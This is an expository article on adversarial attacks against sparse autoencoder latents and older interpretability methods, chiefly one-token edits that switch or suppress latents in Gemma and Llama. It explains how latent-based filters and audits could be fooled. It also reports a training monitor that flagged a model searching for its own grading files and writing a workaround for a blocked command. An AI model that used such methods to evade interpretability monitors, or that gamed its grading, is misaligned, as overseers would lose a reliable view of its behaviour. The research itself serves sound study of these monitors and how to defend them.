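# Adversarial manipulation of sparse autoencoder features and dictionary-based interpretations

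## What is a dictionary latent, and what does it mean to manipulate one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a larger one to see what the larger one represents. It takes the list of numbers that the larger model computes at one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Each direction has one unit, called a latent, which is either active or inactive on a given input. Researchers give latents names such as "security bypass" and treat the active ones as a summary of what the model is processing.

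Adversarial manipulation means deliberately making a small change to the input so that this summary comes out wrong. Most of the direct evidence that this is possible comes from a few 2025 and 2026 studies of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector called the activation, which often has thousands of entries. Image models do something similar with pictures. In large language models, it seems to be rare for a single entry to track one recognizable property, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

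The usual working assumption is that meaning lies in directions and not in single entries. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, for example "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and each feature i has its own direction w_i in the space of activations. When features are present with strengths f_1, f_2 and so on, the activation is their weighted sum:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

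The best-known support for this assumption comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". But the assumption has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, discusses models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction captures.

If all feature directions stood at right angles to one another, reading a feature would be easy: the dot product of h with w_j would give exactly f_j. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions, and models appear to represent more features than that. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It is feasible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The price is interference. With directions of length one, the dot product becomes

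⟨w_j, h⟩ = f_j + Σ_{i≠j} f_i ⟨w_i, w_j⟩

The first term is the strength of feature j. The sum is the false part of the reading, to which every other active feature contributes its own strength times its overlap with direction j. (Shi and colleagues write a more general version, in which the read-out direction may differ from w_j and the activation may contain a remainder that no feature accounts for.)

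In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions overlap by about 0.31, and the others by about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and its neighbors read 0.31, so a cutoff of 0.5 correctly identifies the active feature. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points along direction 2. Feature 2 then reads 0.62 despite being inactive, while features 1 and 3 read only 0.19 each, so no cutoff can select the two active features without also selecting feature 2.

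Real layers have more room for feature directions. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, 10,000 feature directions in 1,000 dimensions need only overlap by about 0.03 in the worst pair, though the overlap in trained models may be larger. Sparsity also helps, because if most features are absent on most natural inputs, troublesome combinations seldom occur. This gives much less reassurance about an input that someone has searched for because it produces such a combination.

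### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained model nobody knows the feature directions in advance. An SAE is an attempt to estimate them from a large collection of activations. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps as

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function φ that sets most entries to zero. The result z has one entry per latent. The decoder, on the second line, rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of W_dec, each scaled by the strength of its latent. These columns are the dictionary. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the decoder fails to rebuild.

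Dictionaries are much wider than the activations they describe. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's model Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. Training rewards a small reconstruction error and penalizes or caps the number of active latents, whose average is called L0. For a given training method and dictionary size, a lower L0 usually means a worse reconstruction.

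That objective rewards accurate reconstructions from sparse codes but has no term for concepts. A given latent therefore may not match a feature of the model, which is why Shi and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature". The encoder also computes z in a single pass instead of searching for the sparse code that best fits the activation. The resulting shortfall, called the amortization gap, is one possible reason latents activate incorrectly.

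How φ determines which latents are active matters a good deal for manipulation. Suppose five latents have pre-activations (their values before φ is applied) of 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5.

The oldest rule, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so four of the five latents are active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that when a concept is absent, the pre-activation is often low but still above zero, so ReLU produces false positives. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also reduce the strength of every genuine detection.

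JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ, sets values below θ to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with θ = 1. With that threshold for every latent, only the latents at 3.0 and 1.2 remain nonzero.

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations rather than applying a fixed threshold, so with k = 3 the latents at 3.0, 1.2 and 0.8 are active.

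Each of these rules uses a continuous value to decide whether a latent is active, so a small change near the boundary can switch the latent on or off. Under JumpReLU, the latent at 0.8 becomes active if its pre-activation rises by just over 0.2. Under TopK, a latent can switch off even when its own pre-activation stays the same. For example, if the value at 0.1 rises to 0.9, the latent at 0.8 drops out of the top k.

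After training, latents have numbers but no names. To label one, researchers run the model over a large set of texts or images, collect the examples on which the latent is most active, and look for what these have in common. A person or a language model then writes a short description. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions for many open SAEs, and Li and colleagues use them in their examples. Each label is a guess based on the latent's strongest activations, and how well these labels hold up in tests is a separate question. A user who sees "latent 4,071 is active" will usually act on the label because they have no other way to tell what the number means.

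### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed very slightly to make a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term similarly and adds that the change can be too small for a person to see.

In the standard image example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a slight change to the pixels, invisible to the eye, it labels the photograph as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

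Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a simple explanation of how tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a network. Suppose a unit computes the dot product of the input with a weight vector w. If each of the n input values moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change pushes the result the same way and the total grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For an image, the combined effect therefore increases with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has very little effect on average, because its contributions tend to cancel. In their demonstration on the image classifier GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. An SAE's encoder also computes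 dot products, but its input is an activation instead of pixels.

Text can't be changed in such tiny steps, because a token is either there or not. Attackers therefore add or swap a few tokens and try to preserve the meaning. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) uses a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to search for short, irrelevant sentences, then tries them on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1. Appending "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a math problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

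A "small" change is harder to define for text than for images. Li and colleagues count the tokens that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, and explicitly assume that a small count means a small change in meaning. This often holds, but inserting the single token "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Latents that switch after such an edit may be correctly reflecting the new meaning.

### Changing the latents, the output, or both

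A classifier can be wrong only in its output, but adding an SAE means that the interpretation of the latents can also be wrong. A small change to the input may affect either one without affecting the other.

| | Output unchanged | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Latents unchanged** | The edit makes no difference to the model's behavior or to the reading. | The model behaves differently, and the reading gives no sign of it. |
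| **Latents changed** | The reading is different, although the model behaves as before. | The reading and the behavior change together. |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the latents track the model's behavior, at least on this crude test. The other two cells are the subject here. In the bottom-left cell, an attacker switches latents on or off while the output stays the same. The attack can cause spurious activation, where a latent fires although its concept is absent, or suppression, where a latent doesn't fire although its concept is present. In the top-right cell, the attacker changes the model's behavior but leaves the latents as they were.

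The SAE equations put some limits on that last case. The reconstructed activation ĥ depends only on z, so if every latent keeps its exact strength at every token of a layer, ĥ is unchanged, and whatever altered the output must have passed through the reconstruction error. In practice, an attacker often has an easier task, because a monitor may check only some of the tokens, or only which latents are active and not how strongly.

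The word "unchanged" can also mean different things. A researcher might compare the text the model writes or the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Li and colleagues mostly examine the model's activations instead. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations and check whether it still detects a broad property, such as the harmfulness of a request, after the edit. An attack can leave the output unchanged by one of these measures and not by another, so the table's categories depend on which measure is used.

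People care about these two cells because SAE readings have begun to inform decisions about real models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had tried using SAE latents in the alignment assessment of a new model, an audit of whether the model behaves as intended. Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a monitor that ran during training. It tracked chosen latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded), and flagged a transcript when one of them reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched a filesystem for the files that defined its own grading while a latent labeled "strategic manipulation" was active. In a separate analysis, latents for evasion and secrecy fired as the model wrote a workaround for a blocked command, although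 its text did not mention concealment. The method is attractive because latents may pick up something that a reader of the transcript would miss.

Using latents to filter requests or audit models also gives people a motive to manipulate them. Li and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which the provider and user of an explanation share the same goals, from adversarial ones, in which their goals conflict. A user who wants to get a harmful request past a latent-based filter would try to suppress the latents it checks for, and a company facing an audit might want its model's latents to look benign. Even without an attacker, latents become difficult to label if unrelated prompts can activate nearly the same set of them, because it is then hard to say what any one of them stands for.

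## How were earlier interpretability methods manipulated?

Researchers had learned to manipulate the explanations of image classifiers well before the 2025 attacks on SAEs. An attacker who controls only the input, such as a user who uploads a picture, needs a new perturbation for each input. But an attacker who controls the weights, such as the company that trained the model, can alter the model once and get false explanations for unmodified inputs. Control of the weights matters most in an audit, because the company decides which model to hand over.

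### Changing the input

An early attack of this kind went straight for the activations. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for a slightly altered source whose activation at a chosen layer came as close as possible to the guide's:

minimize ‖φ(I) − φ(I_guide)‖² while no pixel of I differs from I_source by more than δ

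Here φ turns an image into its activation at that layer. They mostly used δ = 10 on the 0 to 255 color scale, a change that is hard to see. At a late layer of the classifier Caffenet, the distance to the guide's activation shrank to about 12% of its original value. In one example, a picture of a car had almost the same activation pattern as a picture of a dog.

Sabour and colleagues didn't hold the classifier's output fixed, and it changed too. In 95 of 100 random pairs, the classifier gave the altered image the guide's label, and it never gave the source's. The result shows how far a tiny change in pixels can move an activation, which is the only input an SAE's encoder receives. But it isn't yet an attack on an interpretation, because an SAE at that layer would presumably show the guide's latents, and that would be an accurate reading of what the model had computed.

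The cause is less clear. The linear explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't fit well, because the same search closed only about a fifth of the distance when it used a linear approximation of the network around the source image. The attack also worked on networks with random weights, in some versions about as well as on the trained one, so the architecture may be partly responsible.

Attacks on explanations themselves began with saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. In the simplest version, a pixel's importance is the size of a gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) changed the map while keeping the predicted label the same. Its algorithm alters the image in 300 small steps, each in a direction that makes the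 map differ more from the original, and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. It then selects the image whose map changed most among those that still get the original label. For one photograph of a trailer truck, this moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, while the classifier still predicted "trailer truck".

Their averages over 512 photographs need careful reading because the measure is evidently very sensitive. At ε = 8, even random noise left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after, though the deliberate attacks did much more damage. Their result on influence functions, which estimate how much each training image contributed to a prediction, is clearer. After an attack with ε = 8, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five on average. Random noise of about that size changed the ranking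 only mildly (the rank correlation was still 0.8).

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with second derivatives. In a linear classifier, with score S = wᵀx, the gradient is w for every input, so an attacker has nothing to move. In a nonlinear one, a small step δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a single unit S = g(wᵀx), the relative change in each pixel's importance is

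wᵀδ · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx)

If δ follows the signs of w, then wᵀδ grows with the number of pixels, as in ordinary adversarial examples. In this one-unit model, the same step would also change the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that most disturbs the map generally differs from the one that most disturbs the prediction, which makes it possible to change one without the other.

They also distinguish an incorrect map from an unstable gradient, which matters for dictionaries. The altered image's map correctly shows the gradient at that image. The problem is that the network's gradient changes so abruptly between two images that look the same.

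Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder task. They held the whole vector of class probabilities nearly constant, and turned the map into one that they had chosen in advance. For an image x they looked for a nearby x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation map, g is the network's output, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. In one demonstration the map turned into the words "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

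Their account of why this works is geometric. The inputs that share one exact output value form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface leaves the output alone, but wherever the surface bends, the gradient turns. On a circle with a radius of 0.1, for example, a step of 0.1 along the edge turns the perpendicular by about 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient, scaled to length one, can turn between two points p and p₀:

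‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here λ_max is the greatest curvature in the neighborhood, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The parameter β comes from softplus, a version of ReLU with a rounded corner. Increasing β sharpens the corner and weakens the guarantee.

This suggests computing the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with β around 1 instead of ReLU, while leaving the deployed model unchanged. With this smoothing, Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly, which is a more demanding test. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, and only for gradient maps, so it shows that low curvature protects an explanation but not that high curvature made each attack succeed. The smoothed map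 also describes the copy, which differs slightly from the deployed model.

### Changing the examples that define a concept

Concept activation vectors are closer to dictionary features because they are also directions in activation space, but a person chooses the concept. In TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), a user collects images of a concept, for example stripes, and a set of unrelated images, then runs both sets through the model up to some layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary points toward "striped". To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user computes the dot product of v with the gradient of the zebra score at that layer and averages it over many zebra images.

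In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) perturbed only the stripe images, by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel, and left the model and the zebra images unchanged. Like Sabour and colleagues, they pushed activations toward a chosen point, here the average activation of unrelated images, so the vector v no longer pointed toward stripes. At one layer of the classifier InceptionV1, the score of "striped" for zebras fell from 0.90 to 0.39.

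Random noise on the stripe images lowered that score from 0.90 to 0.62, more than half of the drop caused by the attack. At the three other layers in the same comparison, noise lowered the score by at most 0.08, while every version of the attack brought it down to 0.44 or lower. The attack therefore has an effect beyond noise, but the original 0.90 was not very stable. A targeted version of the attack made "corgi" look important for recognizing honeycombs. Perturbations that Brown and Kvinge computed on InceptionV1 also worked against two models with other architectures.

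This attacker needs access to a small set of reference images, and one successful change corrupts every later explanation that uses them. SAEs also have reference data, the texts or images researchers use to train the dictionary and label its latents.

The original TCAV paper includes a small test in which the attack targeted the model's classification rather than the explanation. It applied TCAV to images altered to make the model classify them as zebras. The distribution of scores for "striped" still differed from that of real zebras, so in this case the explanation gave a usable warning that the classification was wrong.

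### Changing the weights

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race, and who would rather hide this from a regulator than fix it. The developer continues training the model with an extra term in the loss:

classification loss + λ · (difference between the model's saliency maps and the false maps that the developer wants)

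In one experiment, Heo and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet50 so that Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, would highlight the border of every picture. By their threshold, the manipulation succeeded on 97.3% of 10,000 validation images, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. They also tried to swap the saliency maps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. With another saliency method, the swap worked about 95% of the time on the network VGG19 and never on DenseNet121, so success varies a lot with the architecture.

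Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed how the model made its predictions, in which case the new maps would be accurate. They disturbed pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded how quickly the prediction deteriorated. The original maps identified the important pixels of the altered model about as well as they did for the original model, while the new maps did worse than a random order. In the model they tested, the extra training had therefore changed the maps much more than it changed how the model made its predictions.

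*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why such models exist. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A function whose values are fixed on that thin part can have any slope in the directions that lead away from it. Suppose every input has two coordinates and the second is always 0. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ then agree on all the data, but a gradient map of x₁ + 100x₂ assigns nearly all the importance to the second coordinate, which never varies.

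Even without an attacker, classifiers that perform about equally well can have different explanations. According to *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026), explanations based on different measures of distance may not be interchangeable in such cases.

### Falsifying the picture of a unit

A saliency map explains one prediction, while a feature visualization describes one unit of the network using images that activate it strongly. Researchers either pick the most activating images from a dataset, or start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. They also usually label SAE latents by picking the examples that activate them most.

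Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, attacked this selection of top examples. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image classifier, with two loss terms. One pushed each unit's response to its ten top images toward zero, and the other kept the network's outputs close to the original outputs. For the units shown from the last convolutional layer, nearly all of the top five images changed, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. A variant of the attack put photographs of goldfish among the top images of many units at once.

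It's unclear how much of this is deception. The rank correlation between a unit's ordering of images before and after the attack averaged only 0.53, so the units themselves had changed, and the new top images partly describe them accurately. The goldfish attack is somewhat better evidence of deception, since the correlation averaged 0.65. Images synthesized from noise hardly changed under either attack. For one unit, the synthetic image still suggested cats while most of the top photographs showed goldfish, so an auditor who compared the two might have noticed something wrong.

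Synthetic images can be manipulated too. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) relied on the fact that the images generated between the initial noise and the final visualization never look like photographs. They added a small classifier to the network that distinguishes these images from photographs with 99.49% accuracy, and used it as a switch. When the input is a photograph, one altered unit responds to feathers, as it did before. During visualization, the switch connects it to a donut unit instead, so the procedure produces an image of a donut. Adding such a switch to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 changed all the visualizations and reduced accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%.

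An auditor who inspects the architecture could spot these added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid this by changing only the existing weights. Visualization usually starts from a predictable kind of noise. They fine-tune the network so that, in the region between that noise and a target image of their choice, the unit's activation is approximately

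f(q) = −(γ/2) ‖q_target − q‖² + C

where q is the image that the procedure is adjusting and C is a constant. This is a hill with its peak at the target. Each uphill step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ, so if εγ is 0.1, fifty steps leave about 0.5% of it. Natural images lie outside this region, and a further loss term preserves the activations of the whole layer on them. Another fine-tuning attack on synthetic images, which Nanfack and others released after the first version of this work, explicitly protects only the model's performance. In small networks the visualization became a near-perfect copy of the target. In ResNet50 it showed a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, but not the layout of the target picture.

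Synthetic images may be poor guides to a unit's behavior even without tampering. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations produced by synthetic images and photographs in an unmodified InceptionV1. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a synthetic image for a class produced activations about as dissimilar to those of photographs of that class as the activations of photographs from other classes were. They also prove that knowing where a function peaks reveals very little about its other values. Without strong assumptions about the unit, the best guaranteed guess of its activation on a new image is halfway between its lowest and highest activations. The same concern applies to labeling a latent from its top examples.

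### What carries over to dictionaries

An explanation and an output are different functions of the same input and weights, so an optimizer can change one while a penalty keeps the other fixed. This applies to both SAEs and saliency maps. An attacker can keep the objective of Dombrowski and colleagues but replace the saliency map with SAE latents, which is close to what Li and colleagues do with language models. The attacks on feature visualizations may also work on SAEs. Bareeva and colleagues define a feature as the dot product of an activation with any fixed vector, which is how an SAE computes a latent's pre-activation, apart from the bias. However, they tested their attack on output units.

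Much of the theory doesn't carry over to sparse autoencoders, because latents depend on activations, not gradients. A gradient can change sharply while the activation and the output barely change, but a latent's pre-activation can't. To raise it by 0.2, an attacker has to move the activation along the encoder's direction, and the later layers receive the altered activation. The output stays the same only if the change lies mostly in directions to which those layers respond weakly. Smoothing the network's gradients would not obviously prevent that. The freedom to choose gradients away from the data is also less useful to the attacker, because it doesn't change the activations of ordinary inputs.

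A saliency map shifts a little under almost any perturbation, but a latent far below its threshold stays at exactly zero. Its gradient there is also zero, so an attacker who wants to activate it has to work on the pre-activation, which still responds to small changes. In one respect latents are easier to attack than saliency maps, because the attacker needs only first derivatives. Attacks on gradient maps need second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues had to replace ReLU with softplus during the search.

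## Can a small text change switch latents while the model's output stays the same?

Li and colleagues ran the main direct test, which they released in May 2025 and published in revised form at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. By changing a single token, they could usually replace most of an SAE's most active latents, and the language model could usually still say what the text was about. The evidence that the latents changed is strong, at least for the models they tested. It is harder to establish that the model itself was unaffected, because some of the edits also changed what the text meant.

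### Two optimization problems

If latents tracked meaning well, texts with similar meanings would have similar latents, and texts with different meanings would have different ones. Li and colleagues turn the two ways this can fail into two optimization problems. Write z(x) for the latents of a text x, d_x for the number of token edits between two texts, and d_z for a distance between two sets of latents. Starting from a text x₁, the problems are

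maximize d_z(z(x₁), z(x₁′)) over texts x₁′ with d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε

minimize d_z(z(x₁), z(x₂)) over texts x₂ with d_x(x₁, x₂) ≥ δ

The solution to the first shows how far the latents can move when the text barely changes. The solution to the second shows how similar the latents of two very different texts can be. In practice they solve a narrower version of the second problem. They fix an unrelated text x₂ in advance and look for a small edit of x₁ that gives it latents like those of x₂:

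minimize d_z(z(x₁′), z(x₂)) over texts x₁′ with d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε

They describe this as equivalent to the second problem, which is slightly too strong. A text one token away from x₁ is still far from x₂, so any solution is a valid example of two different texts with similar latents. But the search only covers texts near x₁, and there may be better examples elsewhere.

The second problem also relies on the questionable assumption that large edits change a text's meaning. Two paraphrases can differ in almost every token and mean the same thing, in which case similar latents would be correct. Choosing x₁ and x₂ from unrelated topics mostly avoids this.

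An attack based on the first problem is untargeted, and one aimed at a chosen x₂ is targeted. Either kind can work on many latents at once (the population level) or on a single one (the individual level):

| | Untargeted | Targeted at another text |
|---|---|---|
| **Population level** | Replace as many of the most active latents as possible | Make the most active latents match those of the other text |
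| **Individual level** | Switch on one of the least active latents, or switch off one of the most active | Switch on a latent that only the other text activates, or switch off one that only the original activates |

At the population level, the distance is one minus the concept overlap ratio, which is the share of the k most active latents that two texts have in common. Li and colleagues set k to the number of latents active on x₂. At the individual level, the distance is 1 if the chosen latent is active on one text and inactive on the other, and 0 otherwise.

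The attacker may either replace one token of the original or add one at the end, but not both, so a sentence of 15 tokens allows 16 separate attacks. Li and colleagues run all of them and report the average. A real attacker would need only the most effective one, so the averages probably understate how vulnerable a given sentence is.

### How the search finds a token

Gemma 2, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so trying every token at every position would be slow. The usual shortcut is to follow a gradient, but the overlap ratio changes only when a latent enters or leaves the top k, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient of a latent's on/off state is also zero almost everywhere.

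Li and colleagues get around this by using two different scores. They adapt Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make chatbots produce harmful text. Each round of their version has four steps:

1. Compute a smooth loss from the SAE's continuous values, and its gradient g with respect to the embedding of the editable token (the vector that represents this token inside the model).
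2. Estimate the effect of every possible replacement as (e_new − e_old) · g, where e_new and e_old are the embeddings of the new and old tokens, and keep a few hundred of the most promising.
3. Run a random sample of these candidates through the model and the SAE.
4. Score each one with the true measure, either the overlap ratio or the on/off state, and start the next round from the best.

The search uses the gradient only to pick candidate tokens, so a poor estimate wastes some computation and can miss good tokens, but it can't produce a false success. In the first version of the paper, the search ran for 10 to 50 rounds on a single GPU, and Li and colleagues expect more computing power to make the attacks stronger.

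### Models and texts

They attacked Gemma 2 2B and 9B, whose SAEs use JumpReLU, and Llama 3 8B with TopK SAEs. The texts came from four datasets:

- AdvBench, with harmful instructions as x₁ and benign prompts as x₂
- AG News, with business and sports headlines
- SST2, with positive and negative sentences
- a generated set of sentences about art and science

The experiments used 200 pairs for each combination of model, SAE and dataset, selecting pairs whose latents initially overlapped by less than 30% (35% for the smallest model). The individual-level attacks used five latents per task.

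Every text ended with the phrase "The previous sentence is about", and the SAE received the activation at the phrase's last token. The activation at the last token of a plain sentence mostly helps to predict the next word, but after this phrase the next word depends on the topic. Because the phrase follows the edited text, the SAE never receives the edited token's own activation, so an edit can only influence the latents through its effect on the activations of later tokens.

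### What one token can change

After untargeted attacks, only about 20 to 30% of the most active latents matched those of the original text. The pairs of unrelated texts also started with less than 30% overlap. So by this measure, a sentence with one token changed differed from the original about as much as a sentence on another topic did.

In the first version of the paper, the overlap after untargeted attacks was even lower, between 11 and 26%, while unrelated texts overlapped by 31 to 33% on average. A change of topic doesn't easily explain an overlap below that of unrelated texts. Many of the inserted tokens were fragments of computer code, such as "setImageBitmap", which the search added to a sentence about philosophical skepticism. Perhaps such a token puts the model in an unusual state that affects even the latents that the added phrase normally activates.

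The overlap ratio also exaggerates suppression. Suppose k is 50 and an edit adds 20 strong new latents. Twenty old ones then drop out of the top 50 and the overlap falls to 60%, even if every old latent is as active as before.

Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap between the edited text's most active latents and those of the unrelated text. In one example, changing the business headline "Federated sales decline" to "Federated defenses decline" raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%.

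I̶t̶'̶s̶ not clear that the second reading is wrong, though.

 

This headline has only three words, and "defenses" is common on the sports pages. Someone who saw only the new version might well guess that it was about a team. The latents may therefore be responding correctly to a new meaning, and the example shows little more than that one token can matter a great deal in such a short text.

The individual-level results don't depend on a ranking of the top k, at least for JumpReLU. The attacks could switch more than 60% of the selected latents, and about 90% when the aim was to suppress them. Li and colleagues suggest that suppressing features is generally easier than creating specific new ones. This seems plausible, since many changes to an activation will weaken its match with a given direction, and few will strengthen it.

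Attempts to switch on the latents with the lowest activation never worked, and this was the only clear failure. Li and colleagues think most of these are dead latents, which no input activates. If so, the failure is little evidence of robustness. Some could also be working latents too far below their thresholds for one token to activate.

The success rate depends on which latents the attacker wants to suppress. In the first version of the paper, attacks on a text's most active latents succeeded only 23 to 34% of the time, probably because some of these latents are active on almost every text. Attacks on latents that were active on the original text but not on the unrelated one succeeded 82 to 95% of the time. A filter for harmful requests would have to rely on latents of the second kind, because a latent that is active on every text can't be used to separate harmful requests from benign ones.

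A small case study gives the most convincing examples of suppression. Li and colleagues took a latent from Neuronpedia that responds to words like "hurled", "fled" and "fell", together with the sentence that activates it most. In this sentence, a man who was stabbed several times "managed to grab a radio which he hurled against a post". Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at the word "hurled", ten words later, even though its activation there was presumably far above the threshold before the edit. The man still hurls the radio, so the latent now fails to detect an action that the edit didn't change. However, the study reports a few successful cases and no success rate.

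### How much do ordinary edits change?

Li and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms instead of adversarial tokens. Between 66 and 73% of the most active latents stayed the same, and none of the individually selected latents switched. Synonyms therefore reduced overlap by 27 to 34 points, compared with 70 to 80 points for an untargeted attack, so between a third and a half of the attack's effect might come from ordinary sensitivity to wording. A random word would be a closer comparison than a synonym, because it would disturb the meaning about as much as an adversarial token does.

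In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation for why a synonym can replace about 30% of the top latents without switching any of the selected ones. They trained TopK SAEs and measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, latents that were active on at least half of all inputs almost always stayed active. Rare latents, active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs, stayed active only 58% of the time in their largest SAE, and 47% on a bigger set of new texts.

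The latents that disappeared in the paraphrase differed from those that stayed mainly in how close they were to the cutoff. Among the active latents closest to it, 94% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. In one case, a rare latent that barely made the top 128 fell to rank 155, although the paraphrase preserved the sentence's content.

The overlap ratio counts all of these borderline latents. For individual attacks, Li and colleagues chose latents with very high or very low activation on one of the texts, so most were not borderline. Synonyms probably affect the borderline latents but not the chosen ones, while a deliberate search can switch both. The individual attacks are therefore better evidence of adversarial fragility than the drop in overlap, even though the drop looks more dramatic.

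Ordinary instability varies between models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, rare latents survived a paraphrase about 65 to 67% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, but 93 to 99% of the time in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Some losses may be correct, since a rare latent can stand for a particular word that the paraphrase removed.

Related problems also appear in other non-adversarial tests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes latents that look easy to interpret but often fail to fire on new texts similar to the examples that activate them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that disappear when a prompt becomes more specific.

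### Other layers and other models

The first version of the paper has results for several layers, using the sentences about art and science and, for targeted attacks, three-token suffixes. In Gemma 2 9B, targeted attacks raised the overlap with the unrelated text from 47.2% to 64.8% at layer 10, and from 15.7% to 39.1% at layer 40. The gain was somewhat larger at layer 40 (23 points rather than 18), although Li and colleagues note that the final overlap is lower in deeper layers, where the starting overlap is also lower. Untargeted attacks also became more effective with depth, so the fragility isn't specific to one layer.

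They then applied edits they had found on one model to the other. Latents don't correspond across models, so this only works at the population level. Untargeted edits still reduced the overlap with the original by at least 41%, about half their effect on the first model. Synonyms alone can reduce it by around 30%, so much of the transferred effect may be ordinary sensitivity to word changes.

Targeted suffixes kept about two thirds of their effect on another model. This helps an attacker who can't access the weights of the model they want to fool, but it weakens the case that the latents are wrong. There would be little reason to expect an edit that exploited a peculiarity of one SAE to work on another model with a different SAE, whereas both models should respond to added words that carry some of the target text's meaning. In one example, the original sentence is about Islamic architecture,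 the target is about self-driving vehicles, and the search adds "UAV AMC algorithms". A UAV is a drone, so an SAE that shows some latents for vehicles and software after this edit is partly right. But adversarial images often transfer between models too, so transfer alone can't show whether the latents are wrong.

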